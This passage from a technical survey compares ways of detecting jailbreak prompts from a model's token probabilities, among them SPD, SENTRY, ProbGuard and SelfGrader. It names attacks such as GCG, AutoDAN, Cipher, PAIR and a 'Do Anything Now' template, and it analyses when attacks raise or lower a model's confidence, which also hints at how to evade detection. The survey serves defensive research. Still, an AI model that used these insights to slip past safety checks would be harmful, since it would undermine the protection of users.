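| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna 7B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| AutoDAN, Guanaco 7B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Cipher, Llama 2 7B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Cipher, Vicuna 7B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cipher, Guanaco 7B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Most of the detection performance comes from the instruction, and its wording matters somewhat. On Llama 2 7B, four alternative instructions, including "Let's think step by step", gave AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96 on AutoDAN prompts and 0.94 to 0.98 on Cipher prompts. It is unclear whether they helped with Cipher, because the paper gives the AUC without an instruction as 0.96 in one place and 0.93 in another.

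The false positive rates are well above those that Hu and colleagues considered, even though these AUCs look high. At the thresholds that Chen's group reports for AutoDAN, the detector caught 93% of attacks on Llama 2 7B and flagged 13% of benign prompts. On Vicuna 7B it caught 68% and flagged 23%. GCG prompts on Llama 2 7B were much easier to detect, with 99% caught and 2% of benign prompts flagged. No service could refuse 13% of benign prompts, so on most of these models it would be better to use the score to trigger a closer check than to refuse prompts outright.

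Another drawback of the method, besides running time, is that every user gets an answer to a slightly different prompt from the one they typed. The group says that the effect on benign answers is small, but in one of its own tests the instruction raised the share of answers that a judge model preferred to a reference model's from 9.4% to 19.6%. In another, the score fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The first result is an improvement, but it suggests that the instruction can change answers quite a lot. An operator whose system prompt already contains careful instructions would need to check that the extra sentence does no harm.

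Chen and colleagues also built a version whose instruction is learned. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Training adjusts the instruction's embeddings directly, so they need not correspond to real words. The training pushes the first-token distribution towards certainty for benign prompts and towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary for jailbreaks. The group trained the instruction on GCG and AutoDAN prompts, and on Vicuna 7B the AUC for AutoDAN rose from 0.80 to nearly 1. For attacks not in the training data, the gains on that model were smaller, from 0.86 to 0.93 for Cipher and from 0.80 to 0.86 for handwritten jailbreaks. Only someone with the model's weights can train or use such an instruction, so a developer who works through an API cannot.

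### When jailbreaks raise confidence

Free Jailbreak Detection assumes that jailbreaks lower a model's confidence in the first token of its answer. Chen and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The attack text may draw attention away from the rest of the prompt, a suppressed refusal may compete with the harmful answer, or the prompt may be unlike anything in the training data.

On Llama 2 the premise holds up well. With temperature scaling but no instruction, the 7B model's AUC was at least 0.88 for every type of attack. Vicuna 13B is another matter:

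| Attack on Vicuna 13B | AUC without instruction | AUC with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Cipher | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| GCG | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| PAIR | 0.53 | 0.996 |
| Handwritten, competing objectives | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Handwritten, mismatched generalization | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| AdvPrompter | 0.90 | 0.72 |

AutoDAN prompts raised Vicuna 13B's confidence, while prompts from AdvPrompter, which uses a language model to write readable suffixes, lowered it. A rule that detects one of these attacks misses the other, as with perplexity.

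The raw score already separated AutoDAN prompts from benign ones at least as well as the full method did, since reversing the rule turns its AUC of 0.05 into 0.95, compared with 0.94 for the full method. For this attack, the instruction mainly reversed the direction of the score. That is still useful, because it put every attack in the table on the same side of 0.5, where one rule can catch them all. But the instruction can also weaken the separation. On Vicuna 7B, GCG prompts had a raw AUC of 0.03, equivalent to 0.97 with the rule reversed, and the full method scored only 0.73.

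Llama 2 and Vicuna probably differ because one tends to refuse more strongly than the other. Many attacks dictate the opening words of the answer or search for prompts that make a chosen opening likely. If the model has a strong tendency to refuse, a refusal is also a likely opening, so confidence falls. A model with a weak tendency follows the instruction with near certainty. A version of "prefix injection", a handwritten attack in the group's collection that tells the model how to start its answer, had a raw AUC of 0.97 on Llama 2 7B and 0.03 on Vicuna 7B. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the same attack scored 0.98 on Guanaco 7B, which doesn't seem especially quick to refuse in the group's other results.

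Confidence in the first token also doesn't show whether the model will comply or refuse. *SDialog* reports that Llama 3 8B gave "I" a probability of 0.95 on plain harmful requests that it was about to refuse. Free Jailbreak Detection would tend to pass such a request as benign, while MULI would tend to flag it. Passing it does no harm if the model then refuses, but an operator who wants a record of attempted misuse would miss the attempt.

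An operator must therefore use labelled attacks to set the threshold and its direction for each model, and recheck both when the model changes. MULI also needs retraining for each model, but it learns the direction separately for every token and does not depend on attacks lowering the model's confidence.

### Models that think before they answer

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that begin their answer immediately. Many newer ones are reasoning models, which write a long stretch of thinking before the answer, so their first token belongs to the thinking. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined four open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the first thinking token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUC was between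 0.90 and 0.97 on harmful and benign prompts combined. A classifier given only the identity of that token had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.60.

The thinking that followed seldom changed whether a model refused. Ri and colleagues cut the thinking off after its first 20% and had each model write several final answers from that point. The answers to a given prompt nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The early signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at its end, so refusal seems to be determined at about the same point in these models as in older ones, even though the first word no longer shows whether the model will refuse.

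The experiment did not cover the first token's probabilities, which are computed from the hidden state and used to choose the written word. The logits are the hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix, so a MULI-style classifier that sees all of them should in principle recover most of what a linear classifier finds in the hidden state. The top token's probability is less promising, because if a model opens its thinking with the same stock word whatever the request, that probability will be close to 1 for every prompt.

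A detector could wait for the first token after the thinking ends, but the provider would already have paid to generate all the thinking. Predicting a refusal is also a different task from detecting an attack. A successful jailbreak ends in compliance, just as a benign question does, so a classifier that perfectly predicts whether the model will refuse would put the two in the same group.

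## Patterns across the first several tokens of the answer

The first token alone gives a detector very little information. An attack can dictate that token, and a model that opens with "Sure" may still refuse a few words later. If a service holds back the first five or ten tokens until a check finishes, the detector can use several times as many probabilities, and the user still sees none of a blocked answer.

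### Single Pass Detection

Candogan and colleagues call their detector Single Pass Detection (SPD). At each of the first five positions of the answer, it takes the 50 most likely tokens and records their negative log-probabilities:

hᵢ = −ln softmax(lᵢ), keeping the entries for the 50 largest logits in lᵢ

Here lᵢ is the list of logits at position i. A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, and a one-in-a-million token contributes 13.8. The softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so the 50 values also reflect how much probability falls on the other tokens. The resulting matrix of 250 numbers describes the shape of five distributions but doesn't record which tokens are in them. MULI instead learns a separate weight for every token, including "Cannot", but uses only one position.

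A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, then labels the matrix as attacked or benign. It places a boundary between two groups of training examples with as wide a margin as possible. The version in SPD measures similarity by distance, so the boundary can curve. A curved boundary can work even if some attacks raise a number and others lower it, whereas a single threshold on confidence relies on attacks always shifting it in the same direction.

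The group chose five positions and 50 candidates after experiments on Vicuna. The detector missed considerably more attacks with fewer than 20 candidates, and positions after the fifth added little.

The main test used an SVM trained on 200 attacks and 400 benign prompts for Llama 2 7B, and on 590 attacks and 400 benign prompts for Vicuna 13B.

| Test prompts | Flagged, Llama 2 7B | Flagged, Vicuna 13B |
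|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99.75% of 800 | 99% of 300 |
| AutoDAN | 100% of 300 | 95.75% of 400 |
| PAIR | not tested | 79.3% of 150 |
| PAP | not tested | 84% of 25 |
| All attacks | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| AlpacaEval (benign) | 0.25% of 400 | 12.5% of 400 |
| QNLI (benign) | 0% of 2,000 | 11.65% of 2,000 |

On Llama 2, the detector is close to perfect, missing two attacks and flagging one benign prompt. On Vicuna, it flagged almost one benign prompt in eight, too many for any service to refuse prompts on this basis. The SVM also needs less training data on Llama 2. With a single example of each attack type, it caught 96.6% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of benign prompts on Llama 2, compared with 76% and 23% on Vicuna. Candogan and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 2's better safety training.

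But some of SPD's errors on Vicuna come from its reliance on the 250 numbers, because the top 50 probabilities separated benign prompts from attacks much less well than the model's hidden states did. When the group trained the same kind of classifier on the hidden states, the false positive rate fell from 12.5% to 0.25% on AlpacaEval and from 11.65% to zero on QNLI. Detection of PAIR prompts rose to 91%, though detection of PAP prompts fell to 64%, or 16 of the 25. A provider already has the hidden states and could use them, so SPD makes more sense for someone without that access. The group also ran a reduced version on OpenAI's models, using the five log-probabilities per token that the API returned.

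The test results probably overstate how well SPD detects attacks. The group's 2,042 GCG prompts share 551 suffixes, and its 1,528 AutoDAN prompts share 619 preambles. They split the prompts at random, so the same suffix could appear in both the training and test sets, whereas Hu and colleagues kept similar prompts in the same set when they tested MULI. Five sixths of the benign test prompts are short factual questions from QNLI, which are easy to recognize as benign. SPD also does much worse on attack types missing from its training data.

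SPD scored lower on Llama 2 7B in an outside test. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports F1 scores, which are like F2 scores but weight the two components equally. SPD scored 0.78 when Alshaalan and Rodrigues trained and tested it on their own collection, and 0.90 when they ran the released classifier on the attack data that Candogan's group had published. The original paper reports 0.99. Alshaalan and Rodrigues have a competing detector, based on lasting rises in entropy as the model reads the prompt. They describe the comparison as supporting evidence only, but the drop is still notable because it occurred on the original group's own attacks.

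### Running time

SPD took an average of 0.23 seconds per prompt on Llama 2 and 0.36 on Vicuna. SmoothLLM, which runs ten altered copies of each prompt, took about 19 seconds on Llama 2, and a similar method called RA-LLM took 4 seconds.

The name "single pass" is slightly inaccurate, because generating five tokens takes five runs of the model. That hardly matters for a benign prompt, since the model would have generated those tokens anyway. The exact timings are less reliable than the overall ranking. In the same comparison, a perplexity filter took 0.39 seconds on Llama 2 even though it generates no text, so some of the differences must come from how the group implemented each method.

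SPD's advantage in accuracy over SmoothLLM also depends on how SmoothLLM recognises refusals. SmoothLLM classifies a prompt by how many of its ten altered versions the model refuses. In the main comparison, it recognised refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", and it wrongly flagged 31% to 58% of AlpacaEval prompts on Llama 2. When Candogan and colleagues replaced the phrase search with the guard model Llama Guard, the best version of SmoothLLM flagged no benign prompts and caught 99.75% of GCG and 97% of AutoDAN prompts, making it about as accurate as SPD. It took 39 seconds per prompt, however, so speed is the clear reason to prefer SPD on Llama 2.

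### Why the unlikely tokens become more likely

SPD grew out of the observation that adding a GCG suffix to a harmful request shifted the first token's logits downwards. The negative log-probabilities also fell, meaning that many very unlikely tokens became more likely.

Candogan and colleagues explain this through the attacker's objective, which in a GCG attack is to raise the probability of a target token such as "Sure". One step of gradient descent towards that goal raises the target's logit and lowers all the others, and they suggest that the lower logits lead to lower negative log-probabilities. They describe this as intuition, not a full proof.

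The argument has a gap, because lowering a token's logit while nothing else changes makes the token less probable and raises its negative log-probability. The observed shift requires the softmax denominator to fall by more than the token's own term. We can work out whether this happens for a single step.

Let s be the target's probability and pₖ the probability of any other token k. A step of size η adds η(1 − s) to the target's logit and subtracts η·pₖ from the logit of token k. The negative log-probability of a token t is −lₜ + ln Σₖ exp(lₖ). If t is very unlikely, its own logit barely moves, and nearly all of the change comes from the sum:

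Δ(−ln pₜ) ≈ η · [ s(1 − s) − Σ pₖ² ], where the sum runs over every token except the target

A negative bracket means unlikely tokens gain probability, which is the shift the group observed. If almost all the probability is on two tokens, the target "Sure" with probability s and a refusal token "I" with probability 1 − s, the bracket becomes s(1 − s) − (1 − s)², or (1 − s)(2s − 1). This is negative when s is below one half and positive when s is above it.

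In this two-token case, the probability of an unlikely token is proportional to √(s(1 − s)) if the steps are small. The table shows how an attack progresses from a 99% chance of refusal.

| Probability of "Sure" | (1 − s)(2s − 1) | Probability of an unlikely token, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.97 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | −0.72 | 3.0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | +0.08 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | +0.01 | 1.0 |

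An attack that moves the model from near-certain refusal to even odds between refusing and agreeing makes every unlikely token five times as probable. If the attack pushes the model further, to near-certain agreement, that increase disappears. The group's explanation therefore works for the shift from refusal to even odds, but fails for the shift from even odds to agreement.

This may explain some of the difference between SPD's results on Llama 2 and Vicuna, since Chen and colleagues found that AutoDAN prompts lowered Llama 2's confidence in its first token and raised Vicuna's. An attack that pushed the target's probability very close to 1 should be harder for SPD to detect, although the group's own attempts to evade the detector failed.

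It also fits an experiment in which Candogan and colleagues told Vicuna to begin its answers to benign prompts with "Sure, here is", which 96.5% of the answers did. The negative log-probabilities rose, whereas attacks had lowered them, and the share of benign prompts that SPD wrongly flagged fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. SPD therefore rarely flags an agreeable opening when the model assigns it high probability.

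The two-token case assumes one dominant refusal. If instead the target has a probability of 0.2 and ten other tokens have 0.08 each, the bracket is 0.16 − 0.064, which is positive, so unlikely tokens lose probability from the first step. This mechanism would give SPD a weaker signal for a model that refuses in many different ways.

Real attacks also don't adjust the logits directly. GCG swaps tokens in the prompt, and the model then recomputes the logits, which may all move together in ways that the algebra leaves out. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the corresponding equations for training, where the weights change and the prompt stays the same. Every update in those equations passes through a matrix K, which describes how a change aimed at one token's logit moves the others. Sums of squared probabilities like the one above appear when K is the identity matrix, meaning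 that each logit moves independently. Logits in a real model aren't guaranteed to move independently, especially when an attacker edits the prompt in discrete jumps.

Candogan and colleagues saw the same shift with attacks that do not optimise a target token's probability, so the gradient cannot be the only cause. More likely, any prompt that splits a model's probability between refusing and complying produces a similar pattern, however the attacker found it.

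### SENTRY: uncertainty over ten tokens

SPD needs examples of successful attacks for its training. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) tried to detect attacks without such examples. Their detector, SENTRY, measures how uncertain the model is over the first ten tokens of its answer and sets its threshold from benign prompts alone. They expected low uncertainty on benign requests, which the model can answer, and on plainly harmful ones, which it has learned to refuse. They expected higher uncertainty on jailbreaks, which should lead the model into text that it has rarely produced.

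The score, called TokenSAR, comes from research on detecting false statements by language models:

TokenSAR = Σᵢ wᵢ · ( −ln p(xᵢ) )

Here xᵢ is the token the model chose at position i. The weight wᵢ measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes when that token is removed. To compute it, SENTRY averages the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the sentence with and without the token, and compares the two averages. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A token that carries the meaning counts for more than "the" or a comma.

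For example, suppose three chosen tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The plain average of their negative log-probabilities is 0.30. If the middle token is the important one and gets a weight of 0.6, with 0.2 for each of the others, the weighted average is 0.46.

Rubenbauer and colleagues call this quantity entropy, but it uses only the probability of the chosen token and ignores how the remaining probability is spread over other tokens. Because SENTRY also has the model pick the most likely token every time, its score is close to Chen's confidence measure, extended from one token to ten and weighted by meaning. It needs only one log-probability per position, while SPD needs 50. The researchers expect it to work through commercial APIs, but they tested only open models.

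The experiment used 50 benign prompts written by a language model, 50 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, and the same 50 requests inside a jailbreak template. For most models, the template combined a "Do Anything Now" persona, randomly inserted colour words, a made-up cipher and an instruction never to apologise. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrases such as "I cannot". The scores in the table are averages over the middle half of each group, and the "unweighted" column leaves out the importance weights.

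| Model | Score, benign | Score, plain harmful | Score, jailbreak | F1, SENTRY | F1, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

On four of these models, jailbreaks scored far above everything else. Llama 2's score of 0.01 on plain harmful requests means it gave each token of its refusal a probability of about 99%. On Vicuna, jailbreaks scored slightly lower than benign prompts, and SENTRY caught only a third of them. The group says the method depends on safety training and shouldn't be expected to work on a model with little of it. The importance weights helped a lot on Mistral, made no difference on Llama 2 and made detection worse on Vicuna.

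The threshold is the third quartile of the benign scores. Setting it this way requires no examples of attacks, but about a quarter of the benign prompts used to set it will exceed it. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught every successful jailbreak, and 72% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, which implies about 19 false alarms among the 100 other prompts.

A larger sample suggests that the rate could be even worse. The third quartile for Llama 3 8B was 0.21 with the original 50 benign prompts. When the group scored 2,000 prompts from another dataset, those they classed as benign had a median average of 0.24, so a threshold of 0.21 would probably flag more than half of them. The group nevertheless describes the original values as "fairly generalizable". Some of the prompts classed as benign were harmful requests that the model had answered, so they may not represent ordinary traffic. Even so,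 the result shows how much the threshold depends on which 50 benign prompts are chosen.

The group calls SENTRY attack-agnostic, which accurately describes how it sets the threshold. The evidence is narrower, because each model received 50 requests in one fixed template. In a second test with 200 prompts of each kind, the F1 score for jailbreaks was between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three Llama 3 models, compared with 0.52 to 0.54 for a small version of Llama Guard. But those jailbreaks used the same templates, and Llama Guard received only ten tokens of each answer, far less text than it needs.

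### ProbGuard: the risk that an answer turns unsafe

After ten tokens, it may still be undecided whether an answer will be harmful. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) define the risk of an unfinished answer as the probability that it will become unsafe if the model continues it, and train a guard model to predict that probability.

Each training example starts with a model's answer cut off after a few tokens. The model finishes that answer 16 times, sampling at a temperature of 1, and a judge model labels each completion as safe or unsafe. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the risk is 0.25. This sampling would be far too slow for live use, so it happens only while preparing the training data. In live use, the guard model makes one prediction from the beginning of the answer.

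The guard reads the user's prompt and the probabilities of the answer's first tokens. Different models split text into different tokens, so the guard can't use another model's probabilities as they stand. Huang and colleagues take the 50 most likely tokens at each position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and convert each token to text. They then look up the guard's own embedding for that text, averaging if the guard splits it into several tokens. The input for position i is a weighted average of these embeddings:

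zᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ · eⱼ

where pⱼ is the rescaled probability of candidate j and eⱼ is its embedding. If "I" has a probability of 0.7 and "Sure" has 0.3, the input is 0.7 times the embedding of "I" plus 0.3 times that of "Sure". An ordinary guard model would get only the embedding of whichever word the software picked. Unlike SPD's matrix, this input keeps information about which tokens were likely.

The group built ProbGuard on Qwen3 8B, an open model, and trained it on the answers of several models to 3,000 harmful prompts.

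### Calibration and the Brier score

AUC measures how well a detector ranks risky cases above safe ones, but not whether its risk estimates are calibrated. If a detector is calibrated, then, for example, about 30% of the unfinished answers it assigns a 30% risk turn out unsafe. An operator needs calibration to set sensible rules, such as stopping an answer when the risk passes 20% in a service for children and 60% in a tool for security researchers.

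The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (actual − predicted)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. The actual risk here is the share of the 16 continuations that the judge labelled unsafe, whereas in most uses of the score the outcome is either 0 or 1. If the actual risk is 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 adds nothing to the score, while a prediction of 0 ("safe") or 1 ("unsafe") adds 0.25.

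Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on answers from Qwen3 8B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to prompts from three safety datasets. After ten tokens, its Brier score ranged from 0.004 to 0.069, and it beat all 13 rival methods in every combination of model and dataset. On Qwen3's answers to prompts from the PKU dataset, it scored 0.0141 and the best rival scored 0.1151. The square roots of these scores correspond to typical errors of about 12 and 34 percentage points.

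ProbGuard may be more accurate than its squared error of 0.0141 suggests, because the target risks are themselves noisy. The group found that risks estimated from 16 continuations typically differed by 7 percentage points from those estimated from 128. Squaring that difference gives about 0.005, so roughly a third of the measured error could come from random sampling.

However, the other guards had a harder task. The group trained ProbGuard to predict this quantity as measured by this judge, while most of the others learned to label text as safe or unsafe under their own rules. Judges also differ widely. On answers with labels from the PKU dataset, the group's judge wrongly called 6% of the safe ones unsafe, and GPT-5 did so for 41%. A calibrated risk of 30% therefore means a 30% chance that the group's judge would label the answer unsafe.

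### Stopping attacks after ten tokens

The group also used ProbGuard to cut off answers from Qwen3 8B under six kinds of attack, including GCG, PAIR and AdvPrompter. Each attack used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 from a similar benchmark, HarmBench. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Guard, after ten tokens | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
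| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| XGuard | 6.8% | 0.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| ProbGuard 8B | 0.83% | 0.67% |
| ProbGuard 0.6B | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With ProbGuard, 5 of 600 attempts succeeded on AdvBench, clearly fewer than the 22 with Llama Guard 3. The difference was small on HarmBench, where 4 of 600 attempts succeeded with ProbGuard and 7 with Llama Guard 3.

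These figures are hard to use without a false positive rate, and the paper gives none for ProbGuard. The group chose each guard's threshold to maximise the F1 score, which takes false alarms into account, on prompts from the PKU dataset. But ProbGuard's training and evaluation prompts came from safety datasets. How often it would interrupt a harmless answer about medication doses or computer security is therefore unknown.

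ProbGuard is also a second language model, so it needs more computing resources than SPD. The version with 8 billion parameters took 36 seconds to process 1,000 answers. The version with 0.6 billion took 13 seconds and used about 3 gigabytes of memory. The smaller version's requirements are modest for a guard model, but SPD's classifier takes only 250 numbers as input.

It is also unclear how much the probabilities contribute. The group trained another version that received only the tokens the model chose. The table gives Brier scores on the PKU dataset.

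| Model writing the answers | Best rival method | ProbGuard, chosen tokens only | ProbGuard, top 50 probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1151 | 0.0159 | 0.0141 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0881 | 0.0286 | 0.0227 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0101 | 0.0055 | 0.0043 |

On Qwen3, the chosen tokens alone account for 98% of the improvement over the best rival. On Gemma 2, the versions with and without probabilities differ by about a thousandth. The group also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual risk across ten bands of predictions. The version without probabilities had a slightly lower error on both models. The probabilities made a clearer difference on Llama 3, where they cut this error from 0.041 to 0.028.

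Most of ProbGuard's advantage therefore seems to come from its training target. A guard trained on sixteen sampled continuations of each opening learns how often that opening leads to a harmful answer, and it can use much of what it learned when given only text. This helps developers whose APIs return no log-probabilities. Someone who runs an open model can produce the training data, and the resulting guard needs only the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer.

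## Asking a model to grade the prompt and reading the probabilities of the grades

The detectors described so far look for side effects of an attack in the probabilities a model computes while reading or answering a prompt. A more direct method asks a model about the suspect prompt, for example whether the request is safe, and allows only a few answers. The software then reads the probability of each allowed answer, not just the one the model prints. Any model can be the grader, so a developer whose API returns only text can run an open-weight model for this.

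### The probability of "unsafe"

Guard models already work much like this. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built *Llama Guard* by training Llama 2 7B on about 10,500 labelled prompts and answers. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation to check, and an instruction to begin the reply with "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can serve as a score. Operators can replace the categories with their own, or list only one to get a separate score for it.

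The score usually comes from a softmax over the two labels alone. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the general formula, which for two labels is:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / ( exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe) )

Here z is a label's logit, and the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 lower than the logit for "safe", the score is 12%. The guard would print "safe", but an operator with a threshold of 10% would flag the prompt. Meta's documentation for a later version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes this kind of thresholding.

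Printed labels hide such differences. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls a printed label a "one-bit degradation" of the probability, since prompts that score 51% and 99% get the same label. Researchers often use the printed label anyway. *DARWIN* (2026) compares six guard models and uses the printed label for five. For the sixth, ShieldGemma, it checks whether "Yes" or "No" is more probable, which amounts to a fixed threshold of 50%.

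A label can appear as several tokens, such as "Yes" and "yes", so *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all the variants among the top k tokens. If an API returns only the chosen token's log-probability, that is still enough to score a prompt when there are only two labels. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of "unsafe" when the guard prints that word, and one minus the probability of "safe" otherwise.

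Some models give verdicts with probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that tuning a threshold is of little use. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reads yes-or-no verdicts from the top 100 tokens. With Google's Gemma, the less likely word usually fell outside the top 100, and its median probability in a sample of 120 verdicts was one in ten billion. The paper therefore gave up on tuning a threshold for Gemma and took the more likely word as the verdict.

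Letting the grader reason first can make this worse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to classify text as safe or unsafe. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 40% of unsafe text when it answered immediately and 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning tended to improve overall accuracy. Reasoning pushed scores towards the extremes, so the model became as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Asking models to state their confidence in words did not solve the problem, and on several datasets it caught nothing at the same false positive rate.

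Guard models' scores are also poorly calibrated. Liu's group tested nine guards on 12 datasets and measured the expected calibration error of their labels. WildGuard had the lowest average error for classifying prompts, at 14.4 percentage points. On a collection of jailbreaks that included GCG and AutoDAN, it had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9 points. A single word could also change the probabilities a lot. The original Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the user's message was a blank space and 18.2% when it was only the word "unsafe".

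Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, found that every public guard they tested had errors above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input, such as a log of an AI agent's actions. Choosing the threshold by measuring false positives on the service's own traffic is therefore safer for an operator than treating the score as an estimate of risk. Rescaling the two labels' logits with a temperature can improve calibration but never changes which of two prompts scores higher.

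### From two labels to a scale of grades

A grader can choose from more than two grades, and the average of those grades, weighted by their probabilities, can then fall anywhere on the scale. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* on a different task, judging which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The average judgment was more accurate than the most likely one in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama 3.1 8B graded each answer from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, averaging raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 72% to 79%, partly because the most likely grades tied in 35% of the pairs and the averages picked the right answer in 69% of those ties. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that using the whole distribution usually helped, although the best range of grades varied with the model and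 the dataset.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks. It puts the user's prompt inside a longer one that describes ten kinds of harm and asks for a maliciousness grade from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely dangerous). The longer prompt also contains graded examples, called anchors, such as asking how to bake a chocolate cake (0) and how to blackmail a coworker (9). The text ends with "Score:", so the next token should be a digit. SelfGrader reads the logits of the ten digits at that position and applies softmax to those ten alone.

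A second prompt asks how benign the request is, with 9 now meaning completely safe. SelfGrader computes an average grade from each question and combines them:

s⁺ = Σᵢ i · pᵢ⁺  and  s⁻ = Σᵢ i · pᵢ⁻

score = λ · s⁺ + (1 − λ) · (Q − 1 − s⁻)

The probabilities of digit i as the answer to the maliciousness and benignness questions are pᵢ⁺ and pᵢ⁻, respectively. Q is the number of grades, and subtracting s⁻ from Q − 1 reverses the benignness grade so that a higher value always means a more dangerous prompt. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. With ten grades, the score runs from 0 to 9, and SelfGrader blocks the prompt if the score exceeds 4.5.

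Suppose a harmful request comes wrapped in a short story, and the grader's probability is split between a harmless reading and a dangerous one. With invented numbers:

| | Maliciousness question | Benignness question | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit probabilities | 2: 0.40, 8: 0.35, 9: 0.25 | 6: 0.45, 2: 0.30, 1: 0.25 | |
| Printed grade | 2 | 6, or 3 when turned around | 2.50 (allow) |
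| Average grade | 5.85 | 3.55, or 5.45 when turned around | 5.65 (block) |
| Average of the top two digits | 4.80 | 4.40, or 4.60 when turned around | 4.70 (block) |

The most likely digit in each reply indicates a harmless request, but most of the probability is on grades that indicate danger. In the last row, SelfGrader also keeps only the most likely fifth of the grades and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This is meant to remove noise from unlikely grades. In this example it also removes real evidence, and the prompt only just exceeds the threshold.

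Both questions and the anchors turned out to matter when the group tested SelfGrader on Llama 3 8B:

| Version | Jailbreaks let through | Benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| No anchors | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Maliciousness question only | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Benignness question only | 75.3% | 0.2% |

(The paper gives 48.47% instead of 75.3% in the last row, but 48.47% is the sum of the six attack success rates, printed in the wrong column.) With only the maliciousness question, SelfGrader blocked 77% of the programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. The anchors also let an operator change the policy without retraining. Adding examples that treated medical advice as forbidden raised the share of medical questions SelfGrader blocked from under 1% to more than 90%, and hardly changed the rate of false alarms on ordinary instructions.

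### SelfGrader's results

The main test used six kinds of jailbreak, including 1,000 handwritten prompts, 315 harmful requests in Bengali, and 600 prompts from ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation. Llama 3 8B was both the protected model and the grader, with 101 grades from 0 to 100. The table's false positive columns cover AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions and OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic.

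| Detector | Jailbreaks let through | False positives, AlpacaEval | False positives, OR-Bench | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 0.77 s |
| Gradient Cuff | 7.7% | 24.1% | 10.0% | 39.76 s |
| GuardReasoner | 24.1% | 1.5% | 9.6% | 11.90 s |
| SelfDefend (intent version) | 29.6% | 0.7% | 8.8% | 5.35 s |
| WildGuard | 39.0% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 4.77 s |
| Llama Guard | 70.1% | 0.4% | 5.4% | 0.71 s |
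| Perplexity filter | 93.7% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.20 s |

The share of jailbreaks that SelfGrader let through is more informative here than the share that succeeded, because Llama 3 refused most of these prompts even without a detector. Only 10% succeeded without one, and SelfGrader cut that to 0.1%. It did worst on the Bengali prompts, letting through 12% of them, probably because Llama 3 8B understands Bengali less well than English.

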